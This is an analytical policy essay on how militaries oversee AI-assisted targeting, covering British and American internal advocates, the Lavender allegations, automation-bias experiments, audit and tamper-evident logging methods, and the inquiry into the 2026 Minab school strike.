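Britain gave the job to senior people in existing posts. After the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936 in November 2024, each of its component organisations nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations with such an officer, from the Army and the Royal Air Force to the UK Hydrographic Office and Sheffield Forgemasters, a steelmaker the ministry owns. The officers must make sure their organisations have suitable policies, training and ways to raise a concern. They also submit a yearly statement backed by auditable evidence.

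A senior officer can summon a project manager and expect them to attend, which is an advantage over a specialist in a small central office. Yet the ministry describes the role of Responsible AI Senior Officer as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". The officers do not test or certify AI systems and are not responsible for deploying them in operations. Project teams manage most risks at the lowest appropriate level and pass the bigger ones up. A novel, risky or contentious use may need approval from very senior officials or a minister, in which case they make the decision, not the Responsible AI Senior Officer.

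Suppose the Army adopts a program that ranks buildings for attack. The Army's senior officer should be able to show that the Army has a risk process, that staff took a course, and that the project team filled in an ethics assessment. The officer could do all this properly without learning how long a targeting officer looks at each building. The yearly statement would still be accurate, because it covers the Army's governance, not individual decisions.

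In its first summary of the statements, published in October 2025, the ministry called the work "formative" and named a shortage of qualified people as the most significant challenge across all the statements. Somewhat more than half of the organisations had introduced AI ethics training and guidance, and a minority said they weren't using AI yet. Larger organisations wanted dedicated teams to support their senior officers, who had often relied on technical experts with other jobs. According to the summary, it has worked well to have working-level officers inside units report AI incidents and pass concerns to the senior officer.

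The summary omits the statements themselves and the evidence behind them. It does not name the systems the officers covered, say how many there were, or report any incident, refusal or disagreement. It says that local management of AI ethics varies but "is appropriate to ethical risks held", and gives no data for checking this. It also refers to "the report's recommendations" but does not list them, so a member of parliament cannot ask in a year's time which ones the ministry has carried out.

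Some of this secrecy is justified, because a list of targeting programs and their faults would help an enemy. The ministry could still publish how many systems the officers covered, how many concerns staff raised, and how many systems changed or stopped as a result, since an enemy would learn very little from those numbers.

The summary is also unclear about how independent the officers are. Each organisation nominates its own officer and can presumably replace them. The officer is meant to oversee both the adoption of AI and its governance. The ministry says that clear rules help it adopt AI faster, which is often true because teams spend less time guessing what the rules are. But when the two aims conflict, the officer has to choose between them while working for the organisation that wants the system.

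### Ethics panels

The British ministry also set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021. Its members come from defence, universities, industry and civil society, and the Ministry of Defence says they include critics. The panel helped write the ministry's AI ethical principles, advised on its 2022 strategy, reviewed draft policies and discussed real case studies. By October 2025 it had met ten times, about once every five months.

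A panel of this kind is most useful early, when a sentence in a draft policy may shape hundreds of later projects. An outside academic can also tell a general things that an officer hoping for promotion might not. But members see only what the ministry chooses to show them, and they can't follow a system through an operation by meeting ten times in four years. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems urged the government to expand the panel's role.

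In the United States, the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside experts, drafted the AI ethical principles that the Department of Defense adopted in February 2020. A year later, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin dismissed all members of the advisory boards under his control, including this one, because the previous administration had filled several boards with political allies in its last weeks. The principles remained, but the people best able to explain their intended meaning were no longer on the board.

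### Military lawyers and the dismissals of 2025

Military lawyers are the internal advocates closest to the decision to attack, although they only advise the commander who makes it. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, and American forces assign lawyers to headquarters that plan and approve strikes. A lawyer there can see the target file and the rules of engagement, and can ask how old the imagery is or why the software scored one building above another. No other advocate routinely sees individual strikes in this detail.

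Military lawyers can influence a commander's decision even though they only advise. If a lawyer writes that a strike would be unlawful and the commander orders it anyway, the note could become evidence at a court martial. But the lawyer's authority comes from the law of war, and most human-control pledges go further than that law. If the target is lawful, the lawyer has no obvious legal ground for objecting that an officer spent only eight seconds on the decision, unless deciding that quickly meant failing to take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

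American law forbids anyone in the Department of Defense to interfere with the ability of the services' top lawyers, the judge advocates general, to give their leaders independent legal advice, or with the ability of lawyers in units to advise their commanders. The judge advocates general normally serve for four years. The president appoints them with the Senate's consent and can also remove them.

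On 21 February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was seeking new judge advocates general for the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. Lieutenant General Joseph Berger lost the Army post and Lieutenant General Charles Plummer lost the Air Force post. The Navy's top lawyer had already retired. Hegseth said the lawyers were not well suited to the job and that he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks to the president's orders.

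The department did not identify any bad advice by the dismissed lawyers, and no public evidence connects the dismissals to AI or to a particular strike. The administration could argue that the dismissals were an exercise of civilian control, because voters choose the president, the president chooses the defence secretary, and unelected officers should not be able to obstruct lawful orders with excessively cautious advice. Some soldiers did complain during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan that legal caution put them at risk. But lower-ranking lawyers could reasonably conclude that unwelcome advice might end their careers, whether or not that was the intention.

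A later dispute shows how a lawyer's advice can fail to stop an operation even if the lawyer keeps the job. In November 2025, NBC News reported that the senior lawyer at US Southern Command had doubted whether strikes on suspected drug boats were legal, and that more senior officials had overruled him. The department denied that any of its lawyers who knew of the operations had raised concerns. Outsiders could not settle this because the government did not release the advice.

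### The American civilian-harm programme

Civilian-harm specialists ask who else is likely to be near the target, a question that lawyers and engineers often leave open. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after analysts mistook an aid worker for a militant. Newspaper investigations then described a pattern of flawed intelligence and weak follow-up in earlier air campaigns. In January 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm, and the Defense Department published it that August.

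The Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan placed specialists in the commands that run operations. Teams with experts on infrastructure and local populations would help commanders predict the effects of a strike, such as a hospital losing water when a substation is hit. Other staff would challenge the assumptions behind a target, because analysts who expect to see a militant tend to read ambiguous behaviour as hostile. Training to counter this tendency would also help an officer working from a machine-generated target list, since automation bias leads people to overlook evidence that a target is wrong. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would collect lessons and send experts to commands that needed help.

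Congress put the centre into law in December 2022, and it began work in 2023 with the Army running it. In December 2023 the department issued an instruction that made the programme part of its permanent policy. For about a year the programme had a legal basis, a budget, written duties and staff in the commands. It was probably the strongest group of internal advocates on civilian harm that any military had built, although it was still hiring and had little time to show results.

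The new administration began dismantling the programme in early 2025. In March, newspapers reported that the department planned to close both the centre and the policy office that coordinated the programme. Supporters of the cuts could point to Hegseth's aim of putting "lethality" first and removing what he saw as restrictions on troops. Former staff have since said that the programme lost most of its people and that the centre survived mainly on paper, because a statute requires the department to operate one. A law that requires an office to exist may therefore not keep it useful unless it also protects the office's staff and budget.

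It is difficult to say how many lives the programme saved, or how many were lost because it was cut back. If a specialist persuades a commander to cancel a strike, nobody dies and the file stays secret. If a strike goes wrong, investigators can ask whether a specialist might have caught the mistake, but they can't test the answer. Comparing civilian deaths before and after the cuts would not settle this either, because the United States fought different wars in those years.

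### Access and dependence

Insiders can act before an attack. A lawyer or specialist in the operations room who sees that a unit is relying on old imagery can ask for a new picture before launch, while a legislator may learn of the problem only months later. Insiders also know details that an outsider would have to learn from them, such as which on-screen warning operators routinely dismiss. They can often get a small change made without a public fight, and a commander may speak more openly to an adviser than to an investigator.

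The superiors who grant this access can also withdraw it. In the American cases, leaders weakened advocates by overruling their advice, leaving posts empty, moving the office, changing the purpose of the job, or dismissing the person. Most of these steps need no public explanation, and several look like ordinary management. Leaving a post empty attracts less attention than a dismissal and may have the same effect.

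Advocates may also weaken themselves by objecting too often. If a responsible-AI officer objects to ten projects in a year and loses all ten arguments, project managers may stop inviting the officer to early meetings the next year. An officer who objects to two projects and wins both will probably do more good, but an outsider who sees only two objections can't tell whether the officer was careful or timid. In the inequality from Feaver's theory, the advocate raises the chance that somebody detects a breach, but the penalty may stay at zero if the only people who hear about the breach are those who wanted it.

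One option would be to let an internal advocate, such as a lawyer, veto a strike or a system. Armed forces resist this with good reason, because a pledge of human control depends on a particular person being responsible, and a commander overruled by a lawyer could blame the lawyer for whatever followed. A veto would also slow urgent decisions, such as whether to shoot at an aircraft heading for a ship. The case for a temporary block is stronger when a program is entering service, because a two-week delay rarely leads to deaths and a senior civilian could lift the block by giving reasons in writing.

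### Protected dissent and fixed terms

Advocates who lose an argument inside the chain of command need a way to raise their concerns outside it. In the United States, a service member may report wrongdoing to a member of Congress or an inspector general, and the Military Whistleblower Protection Act forbids superiors to retaliate. The law covers reports that the service member reasonably believes show a violation of law or regulation, gross mismanagement, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Service members may disclose classified information only to someone cleared to receive it.

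Vague pledges make it harder for insiders to speak up and for outsiders to judge compliance. For example, an analyst whose unit approves 200 software recommendations in a shift, at about 20 seconds each, could report a breach if a written order required two minutes for each. If the standard were "appropriate levels of human judgment", the analyst would have to argue that 20 seconds amounts to gross mismanagement or a specific danger, and might decide that reporting isn't worth the risk.

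The U.S. Department of Defense saw the need for a simpler route in 2022, when its plan directed responsible-AI leads to find ways for users and developers to report concerns. Those reports would go to the chief digital and AI officer, whose office also promotes the use of AI. A person who fears punishment may prefer to complain anonymously to an inspector general, but in September 2025 Hegseth told senior officers that there would be no more anonymous complaints, arguing that weak complaints had ruined careers. That is a real problem, but investigators can often check an anonymous claim against logs without knowing who made it.

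British service personnel have less legal protection. The whistleblowing law that covers most British workers, including the Ministry of Defence's civilian staff, excludes the armed forces, who rely on the ministry's policies. The Official Secrets Act 1989 has no public-interest defence for someone who takes a concern about a secret targeting program to a newspaper. An official channel to someone with security clearance outside the chain of command matters more in Britain because insiders have few lawful alternatives.

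Fixed terms would help with a different problem, the dismissal of advocates whose advice is unwelcome. The four-year term of the American judge advocates general does not secure their tenure if the president can end it at will. A stronger rule would allow removal only for misconduct or poor performance and require the government to give the legislature its reasons beforehand. In the United States, courts might not accept such limits on the president's power over military officers. A duty to give reasons alone is easier to defend, since the president could still remove the lawyer but would have to explain the decision to the senators who would vote on a successor.

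Tenure would not have filled the seven empty posts in the responsible-AI office or kept specialists in the civilian-harm programme. Those advocates needed a minimum staff and a guaranteed right to see projects, and a legislature can tie funding to both. Recording disagreement would be cheaper. Hegseth's counter-drone memo already requires an official who refuses a request to sign an explanation. A similar rule could require a commander or programme manager who overrules an internal advocate to sign one too, and to send a yearly count to the legislature's defence committees. A count of zero would be suspicious in a large military, and the committees could use a sudden rise to decide which files to request.

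## Recording and measuring human decisions

A legislator or inspector who obtains the file on a strike will usually find an approval with a name and a time. This proves only that somebody with the right login pressed a button. To tell whether that person made a real decision, an overseer needs to know what they saw, what choices they had, and how often they notice when the AI's recommendation is wrong.

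*Map of Practices* (Nadibaidze, 2025) gives a useful definition of a real decision, drawn from a University of Southern Denmark research project that consulted 47 military, legal, technical and civil-society experts. The project counts a person as exercising agency if they can understand and reasonably foresee what a system will do, deliberate and decide in time, and act in a way that affects how the system is used. The experts warned against reducing the human role to a veto or "nominal approval". Approval would be nominal if, for example, an officer had standing orders to accept whatever the software proposed.

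### The Lavender allegations

The best-known allegation of nominal approval concerns Lavender, an AI system reportedly used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published it on 3 April 2024, in an investigation that AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces. They cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. The officers said that Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants from surveillance data and scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Four of the officers said that it had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants.

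About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of them. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. The claim about 20-second checks comes from one senior officer, whom the investigation calls B., who said he spent about that long on each target, dozens of times a day, confirming that the person was a man. The militant groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman's name meant an error. B. also said that someone still had to examine the likely harm to civilians before a strike. The 20 seconds were therefore the time he took to accept a person as a target, and other people may have spent longer on the strike.

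If B. checked 60 names a day, he spent a total of 20 minutes on them. An eight-hour shift would have allowed eight minutes per name if he had no other duties, so lack of time alone may not explain the short checks. He said that short checks became the protocol after officers concluded that the system was usually right, and that superiors kept demanding more targets.

The 90% figure is also uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names, the true accuracy could plausibly have been between 86% and 93%. That range would apply only to the minimum score in use at the time, and B. said the army lowered that score on days without enough targets. When the army defined a militant more broadly, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. Each change would have required checking a new sample. If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender had marked 3,700 people in error, but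 outsiders do not know how many of them the military attacked.

The Israeli military denies the central claims. In a statement to the Guardian, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack. The military said it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether somebody is one. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm of each strike. In a December 2024 Washington Post report carried by the NZ Herald, an intelligence official said an officer must sign off on every recommendation from the military's "big data processing" systems.

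A 2023 lecture appears to contradict the Israeli military's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a militant. In footage that +972 and Local Call obtained, the head of an AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. He said the military had used it in the fighting of May 2021. The lecture does not show how carefully officers checked such results after October 2023. The military's and the officers' accounts of those checks could both be accurate, because the military described what its directives required and the officers described what they did.

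There is little independent confirmation of the officers' accounts. The Guardian also reported them, but Fortune (2024) notes that +972 had shared them with the newspaper, so the two reports rely on the same people. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but this finding does not show how long anyone spent reviewing the tools' output. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite later reporting in *What is Human in Judgment?* and think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike was probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

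*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. It also acknowledges that nobody can fully verify the reported claims unless the military gives outsiders access to its systems. A log of when B. opened and approved each file would do much to settle the 20-second claim.

### Experiments on automation bias

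A reviewer with plenty of time may still defer to the software. Researchers can measure this in an experiment, because they know which advice is wrong.

The largest such study with a military task, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the algorithm or analyst as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. Whether the advice was right was random.

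Participants with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident. In their interpretation, novices distrust AI, people who know a bit trust it too much, and people who know a lot are better at judging when to trust it.

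These percentages include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure openness to AI advice more than harmful deference. Participants also had good reason to take advice, because they got an average of only 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right, when guessing would have given them 2.5.

In May 2025 Kahn and Horowitz, with Laura Resnick Samotin, ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. This time they separated right advice from wrong, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets switched to follow wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals include trials in which the advice was right, so the percentages understate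 how often participants switched when the advice was wrong. For trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated the chance of switching to follow it at about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The cadets did better, which is encouraging, but the reason is unclear. The researchers suggest that military training may have helped, though they have not claimed to prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right against 52% for the civilians, and they took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. The adjustments can account for some of these differences, but probably not all.

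Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups refused correct advice in about 45% of trials. That rate would be a serious problem in itself, but it may be an overestimate. The paper describes keeping only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, 236 cadets with five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds would have produced about 519 trials before filtering, close to the 516 the paper reports. If those 516 include rounds in which the AI confirmed a correct answer, many of the apparent refusals were cases of agreement.

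Officers at a targeting desk are probably more likely to defer to software than the participants in this experiment were. The participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a target list sees the software's answer first. The participants also did not have to make 200 decisions in a shift with a superior asking for more. The experiment could not test errors of omission, in which people miss something because the software gave no alert.

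Better software may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose a program is wrong 10% of the time and its reviewers catch 90% of the faults, so 1% of its recommendations are faulty and get through. If an update cuts the error rate to 2% but the reviewers relax and catch only half of the faults, 1% of all recommendations will still be faulty and get through.

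### What a useful record holds

Assaad and Dorsey want developers to make systems auditable from the outset. For a decision-support system, that means recording what the person did as well as what the software did. The Senate bill that would require records of target selection data and logic mainly covers the software. The table below sets out a fuller record, using an invented example in which a program recommends attacking a building.

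| What to record | Example | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation and its evidence | Suspected rocket store, score 82, based on two drone images and a phone intercept | Whether the evidence was recent and supported the recommendation |
| The software version and settings | Version 4.2, minimum score 75 | Whether testers and lawyers had reviewed this version, and whether somebody had lowered the score |
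| What the person saw | One image opened, intercept not opened, warning about an old image displayed | Whether the person could have noticed a fault |
| The time taken | File opened at 09:02:11, target approved at 09:02:31 | Whether the person had time to read what they opened |
| Changes, questions and refusals | Reviewer asked for a newer image and a supervisor declined | Whether people can say no, and what happens when they do |
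| The outcome | Building struck at 09:40, later images show a bakery | Whether the approval was right, and whether the same mistake keeps happening |

The system should save a copy of the screen, or of each item the person saw, as it stood at the time. A link to the target's file isn't enough, because analysts may update the file an hour later. An article in War on the Rocks points out that after the erroneous American strike in Kabul in 2021, a review could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. Investigators can't do that if a program nominated the target through steps that nobody can trace.

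The record should also cover the options that the software never showed the person. War on the Rocks describes a "triage trap", in which the software determines which options a commander sees. If a program scans 400 buildings and lists 50, the officer may review all 50 carefully and not know that the program left out a more important target farther from any homes. An inspector would need to see at least a sample of the other 350.

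A military should limit how closely it watches its own staff. The experts in Nadibaidze's study wanted consistent records of who uses which tools, but one of them cautioned against extensive surveillance and favored trust and good communication within a team. A camera that tracked an operator's eyes would provide better evidence of attention than a list of opened files, but it would also encourage operators to stare at the screen just to appear attentive. A list of files, times and actions is probably enough for most purposes, and the software can produce it without giving the operator more work.

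### Workloads and approval rates

An inspector can use a staff roster and a daily count of recommendations to check whether reviewers had time to read every file, without seeing any secret intelligence. Ten reviewers who each work eight hours have nearly five minutes for each recommendation if they receive 1,000, but less than 58 seconds if they receive 5,000. If it takes three minutes to read a file, they can't have read all 5,000.

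The average can hide large differences in how long the team spends on each decision. With 5,000 recommendations, the team might spend 10 seconds on each of 4,000 and four minutes on each of the other 1,000. That could be sensible if the 4,000 were empty vehicles that a drone had already filmed from several angles, but reckless if they were homes. An inspector therefore needs to know the time spent on each decision and the type of target.

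Averages for a whole campaign are even harder to interpret. War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, a tempo widely cited for the war between the United States and Iran, leaves about 86 seconds per decision. That would be true if one person handled every strike in turn. Ten teams working in parallel around the clock would have more than 14 minutes per strike, and planners may have reviewed some of the targets months before the war. The figure does not show that anybody decided in 86 seconds, but it is a good reason to ask how many people reviewed the targets and when.

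Approval rates are also easy to misread. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, 10 of them faulty. A careful team finds and rejects those 10. A careless team rejects 10 at random to look busy, and has about a 90% chance of approving every faulty one. Both teams have an approval rate of 99%.

An approval rate is much more informative if the overseer also knows how often the program is wrong. Suppose independent analysts check a sample of its output and find that 10% is faulty. In a batch of 1,000 recommendations, about 100 would be faulty, so a team that approved 99% of the batch must have approved at least 90 faulty ones. The overseer could establish this without watching the team at work.

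### Seeded tests and random audits

A seeded test mixes known faulty recommendations with ordinary ones to measure how many of the faulty ones reviewers catch. If testers plant 60 faults and reviewers catch 54, the observed catch rate is 90%. Because 60 is a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 80% to 95%. At those rates, if the program produces 100 real faults in a month, reviewers would miss between 5 and 20 of them.

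The overall rate can hide poor detection of subtle faults. Perhaps 40 of the 60 faults were obvious, such as coordinates in the sea, and reviewers caught all of those but only 14 of the 20 subtle ones, or 70%. Testers should base the subtle faults on real mistakes. B. described a common one, in which a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger and the system marked the new user. Testers also have to count how many sound recommendations the reviewers rejected, since a team that rejected everything would catch all 60 faults.

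Reviewers behave differently if they know they are being tested or if faults suddenly become common. If one recommendation in five is faulty during a test, compared with one in a hundred normally, the team will probably look more alert than it is. Planting 60 faults at a rate of one in a hundred takes 6,000 recommendations, or six days' work for a team that handles 1,000 a day. Somebody outside the unit should choose the faults and the test dates.

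A planted fault must never lead to a real strike. A simulator is the safest place for the test, but reviewers would know that nothing was at stake. In live work, the software could automatically block a planted target after the reviewer's decision, and a second person with a list of the planted targets could step in if the block failed. Many commanders would refuse to allow this during a battle, and their objection would be reasonable. They would have less reason to refuse during exercises that use the same screens, workload and staff.

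Seeded tests could also help evaluate new safeguards. War on the Rocks proposes using AI as a "live red team" that challenges targeting recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This might alert a tired officer to an old image, but it might also lead the officer to assume that any target the second program had not challenged was sound. Testers could plant the same kinds of faults with and without the second program and compare the catch rates.

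A random audit instead estimates how often people break a rule, such as a requirement to open at least two sources of evidence before approving a target. Suppose auditors draw 300 decisions at random and find no breach. As with the error-free trials of the launcher-hunting drone, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. In a unit that makes 5,000 decisions a day, a 1% rate would mean 50 breaches a day.

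A clean audit can also miss a problem in one part of a unit. Suppose the night shift makes 5% of all decisions and breaks the rule in a tenth of them. A random sample of 300 would include about 15 of its decisions, and there is roughly a one in five chance that none of them would be a breach. Auditors can reduce this risk by taking extra samples from night shifts, new staff and strikes on homes. They must draw the sample themselves from a complete list, because they would learn very little from 300 files that the unit picked.

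A unit's reviewers may pass the audit by opening two sources every time, as the rule requires, and still miss a third of the faults in the seeded test. Overseers who can run only one of these checks should probably choose the seeded test, because it measures how well reviewers catch faults.

### Tamper-evident records

These checks all depend on an accurate log. If a strike kills a family, somebody in the unit may be tempted to change the recorded review time from 12 seconds to 120. A tamper-evident record lets an inspector detect such a change, though it does not prevent it.

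1. **Fingerprint each entry.** The software runs the entry through a hash function, a formula that turns text of any length into a short string of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. Changing one digit in the entry produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second entry with the same one.
2. **Chain the fingerprints.** Before the software fingerprints the second entry, it adds the first entry's fingerprint to it, and so on down the log. Suppose that the first three fingerprints, shortened to four characters, are 7c1e, b940 and 03fa. If somebody later alters the first entry, all three will change.
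3. **Lodge them with an outside body.** Every hour, say, the unit sends its latest fingerprint to an organisation it does not control, such as a court, the legislature's auditor or, under some future treaty, a foreign inspectorate. The fingerprint does not disclose the target. The software should add a long random number to each entry, however, or an outsider could guess the wording of a short entry and test the guess.
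4. **Compare them at inspection.** Inspectors recalculate the chain from the unit's log and compare the results with the fingerprints that the outside body holds. A mismatch means that somebody changed, removed or inserted an entry after the unit lodged the fingerprint.

The third step is essential because a unit that controls its own computers could alter an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint in seconds, but it could not alter the copy in the court's safe. The cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described this inexpensive technique in 1991. A company they founded went on to print its fingerprints every week in the New York Times classifieds, where no one could change them unnoticed.

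The chain cannot reveal a decision that nobody logged. If an officer phones in a target and the crew attacks it, the log will omit that strike but be complete and correct otherwise. Inspectors can look for such gaps by comparing the log with records kept by other people for other reasons, such as the number of bombs a squadron drew from its store. The squadron would have to explain any bombs with no matching entry. The same comparison could expose a unit that kept two logs and submitted fingerprints only from the clean one.

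False entries are harder to detect than altered ones, because a hash chain only reveals changes made after an entry is recorded. An operator may open a file, talk to a colleague for four minutes and then approve the target, and the log will show a four-minute review. Automatic recording makes it harder for operators to invent what they looked at, although whoever maintains the software could still make it record something false. The log can also be altered undetected in the hour before the unit lodges its fingerprint, and a forward unit without a connection may have to wait a day to lodge it.

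A unit might also lose the log. The outside body's fingerprints would prove that a log had existed, but nobody can reconstruct an entry from its fingerprint. If losing a log brings only a reprimand while altering one brings a severe penalty, a guilty unit will lose it deliberately. The rules should therefore treat an unexplained loss as seriously as an alteration, and require a second encrypted copy stored elsewhere.

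### Gaming, fast decisions and earlier control

Officers may object that people will manipulate any measure that affects their careers. If commanders rank units by review time, operators will leave files open, and if they reward refusals, reviewers will refuse weak recommendations that no one would have acted on. This is a good argument against using a single number as a target, but it applies less to seeded tests, because the easiest way to catch hidden faults is to look for them. A unit that knew the test date could still put its best reviewers on duty. Overseers could also use unusual numbers to decide which units to inspect rather than whom to promote.

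Another objection is that a fast decision can be a good one. An analyst who has watched a site for six hours may need only two seconds to approve an attack when a launcher rolls out of a shed. The experts in Nadibaidze's study supported limits on speed but allowed exceptions, such as defence against a fast incoming threat. Distrusting the machine is not always safer, either. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the result under extreme stress.

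A short review time should therefore prompt questions, not serve as proof of a breach. A test seeded with known faults can help answer them. If reviewers who take 15 seconds catch 90% of the faults and those who take three minutes catch 91%, a minimum review time would achieve almost nothing. If the faster group catches only 55%, the commander has a problem even if the reviewers are experienced.

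The hardest objection to answer is that people may exercise control well before an attack. According to War on the Rocks, automated air defences complete engagements without human intervention, within limits that a person set in advance. Assaad and Dorsey call for human control at every stage from developing a target to assessing the damage. A log of the last few seconds could miss most of that control. In 2003, two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. An investigator would want to know who had established that practice, and might learn little from how quickly the crew pressed a button.

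The Lavender allegations support this objection. If the officers' account is accurate, B.'s 20-second checks mattered less than the earlier decisions to adopt the lists after one sample and to lower the minimum score on slow days. Two of the officers said the army had also decided to accept the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. People made all of these decisions, and a useful record would include standing decisions like them, naming who made each one, what evidence they had, what area and period it covered, and what error rate they accepted.

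A government could abuse this argument by claiming that every strike is under human control because a general once approved the software. Overseers can respond by asking how much the earlier decision settled. A commander who permits attacks on missile launchers in ten square kilometres of empty desert for six hours can reasonably foresee what the weapon will hit, but one who permits attacks on anyone scoring above 75 in a territory of more than two million people cannot foresee who will die. If the second commander signed the order knowing that one name in ten was wrong, the record would be good evidence of a human decision, and a court or legislature would know whom to question.

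## Investigating strikes after civilian harm

After a strike kills civilians, investigators work backwards to find out who chose the target, what they knew and which checks failed. The most important case so far with AI in the targeting process is an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Iranian state media counted 168 dead, but there is no final count, as Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes. The school stood on land that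 had been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. A wall separated it from the compound by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls beside a football pitch.

People give a Tomahawk its target, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon. American doctrine also calls for analysts, lawyers and commanders to review a proposed target before launch. If they all approved this target, the United States formally kept its human-control pledge even though the strike destroyed a school.

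### Who notices and who opens the inquiry

A military that attacks from the air often has nobody on the ground, so it may learn of civilian deaths from drone footage, journalists, aid groups or the enemy. After Minab, some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, officials told Bloomberg. Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* reported within a week that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* recounts that the administration at first pointed to Iran, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess. Fragments can show whose missile it was, but investigators need other evidence to learn why it was aimed at a school.

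In the United States, the command that carried out a strike normally decides whether to open an inquiry. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), ordered the inquiry into the Minab strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside the command would lead it, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). An outsider has less reason to protect the people who built the target list, but the officer who ordered the inquiry still headed the command that conducted the attack.

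There is a good argument for leaving investigations to the military, which holds the records and can order its people to answer questions. The UN human rights office also said that the forces behind the attack had the duty to investigate it. But a command that maintains it did not carry out an attack has no reason to open an inquiry into its own conduct. On the same day as the Minab strike, missiles hit a sports complex in the town of Lamerd, and UN investigators later said that 22 civilians had died. Centcom said in March that it had launched no strikes into Lamerd that day.

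### Records and witnesses

Investigators should secure the records in the first few days, before people overwrite them. For a strike like the one in Minab, these would include the target file, the available imagery, the edit history of the intelligence database, the launch records and the logs showing what each reviewer opened. Investigators also need a copy of the software as it was at the time of the strike, because Palantir, which makes Centcom's targeting platform, has since added new checks to the platform. If nobody kept the February version with its settings and inputs, investigators can't rerun the target to see what the platform would have displayed. The department has not said publicly whether anyone kept that version.

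Launch records should show to the second how far apart the two missiles were. A photo caption carried by Fox News puts the gap at about 40 minutes, but N.R. Jenzen-Jones, a munitions specialist who studied images for Reuters, thought the strikes on the school and the compound were simultaneous or nearly so. Forty minutes might have given somebody time to look at new imagery and cancel the second missile, but a few seconds would have been too short. Outsiders are still comparing witness accounts. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites a resident who said that at around 10 a.m. school staff began calling parents to collect their children. The provincial governor put the attack at 10.45.

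The witnesses have to include many people besides those who approved the launch. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. They would also want to hear from whoever maintained the database, the civilian-harm specialists who were not consulted, and Palantir's staff. Several former senior officers now work for Palantir, and some of them keep the software running at Centcom's headquarters in Tampa. They may know what users believed the software could do, but a general can't order a company's employee to testify as he can order a captain. He also can't easily question survivors in an enemy country.

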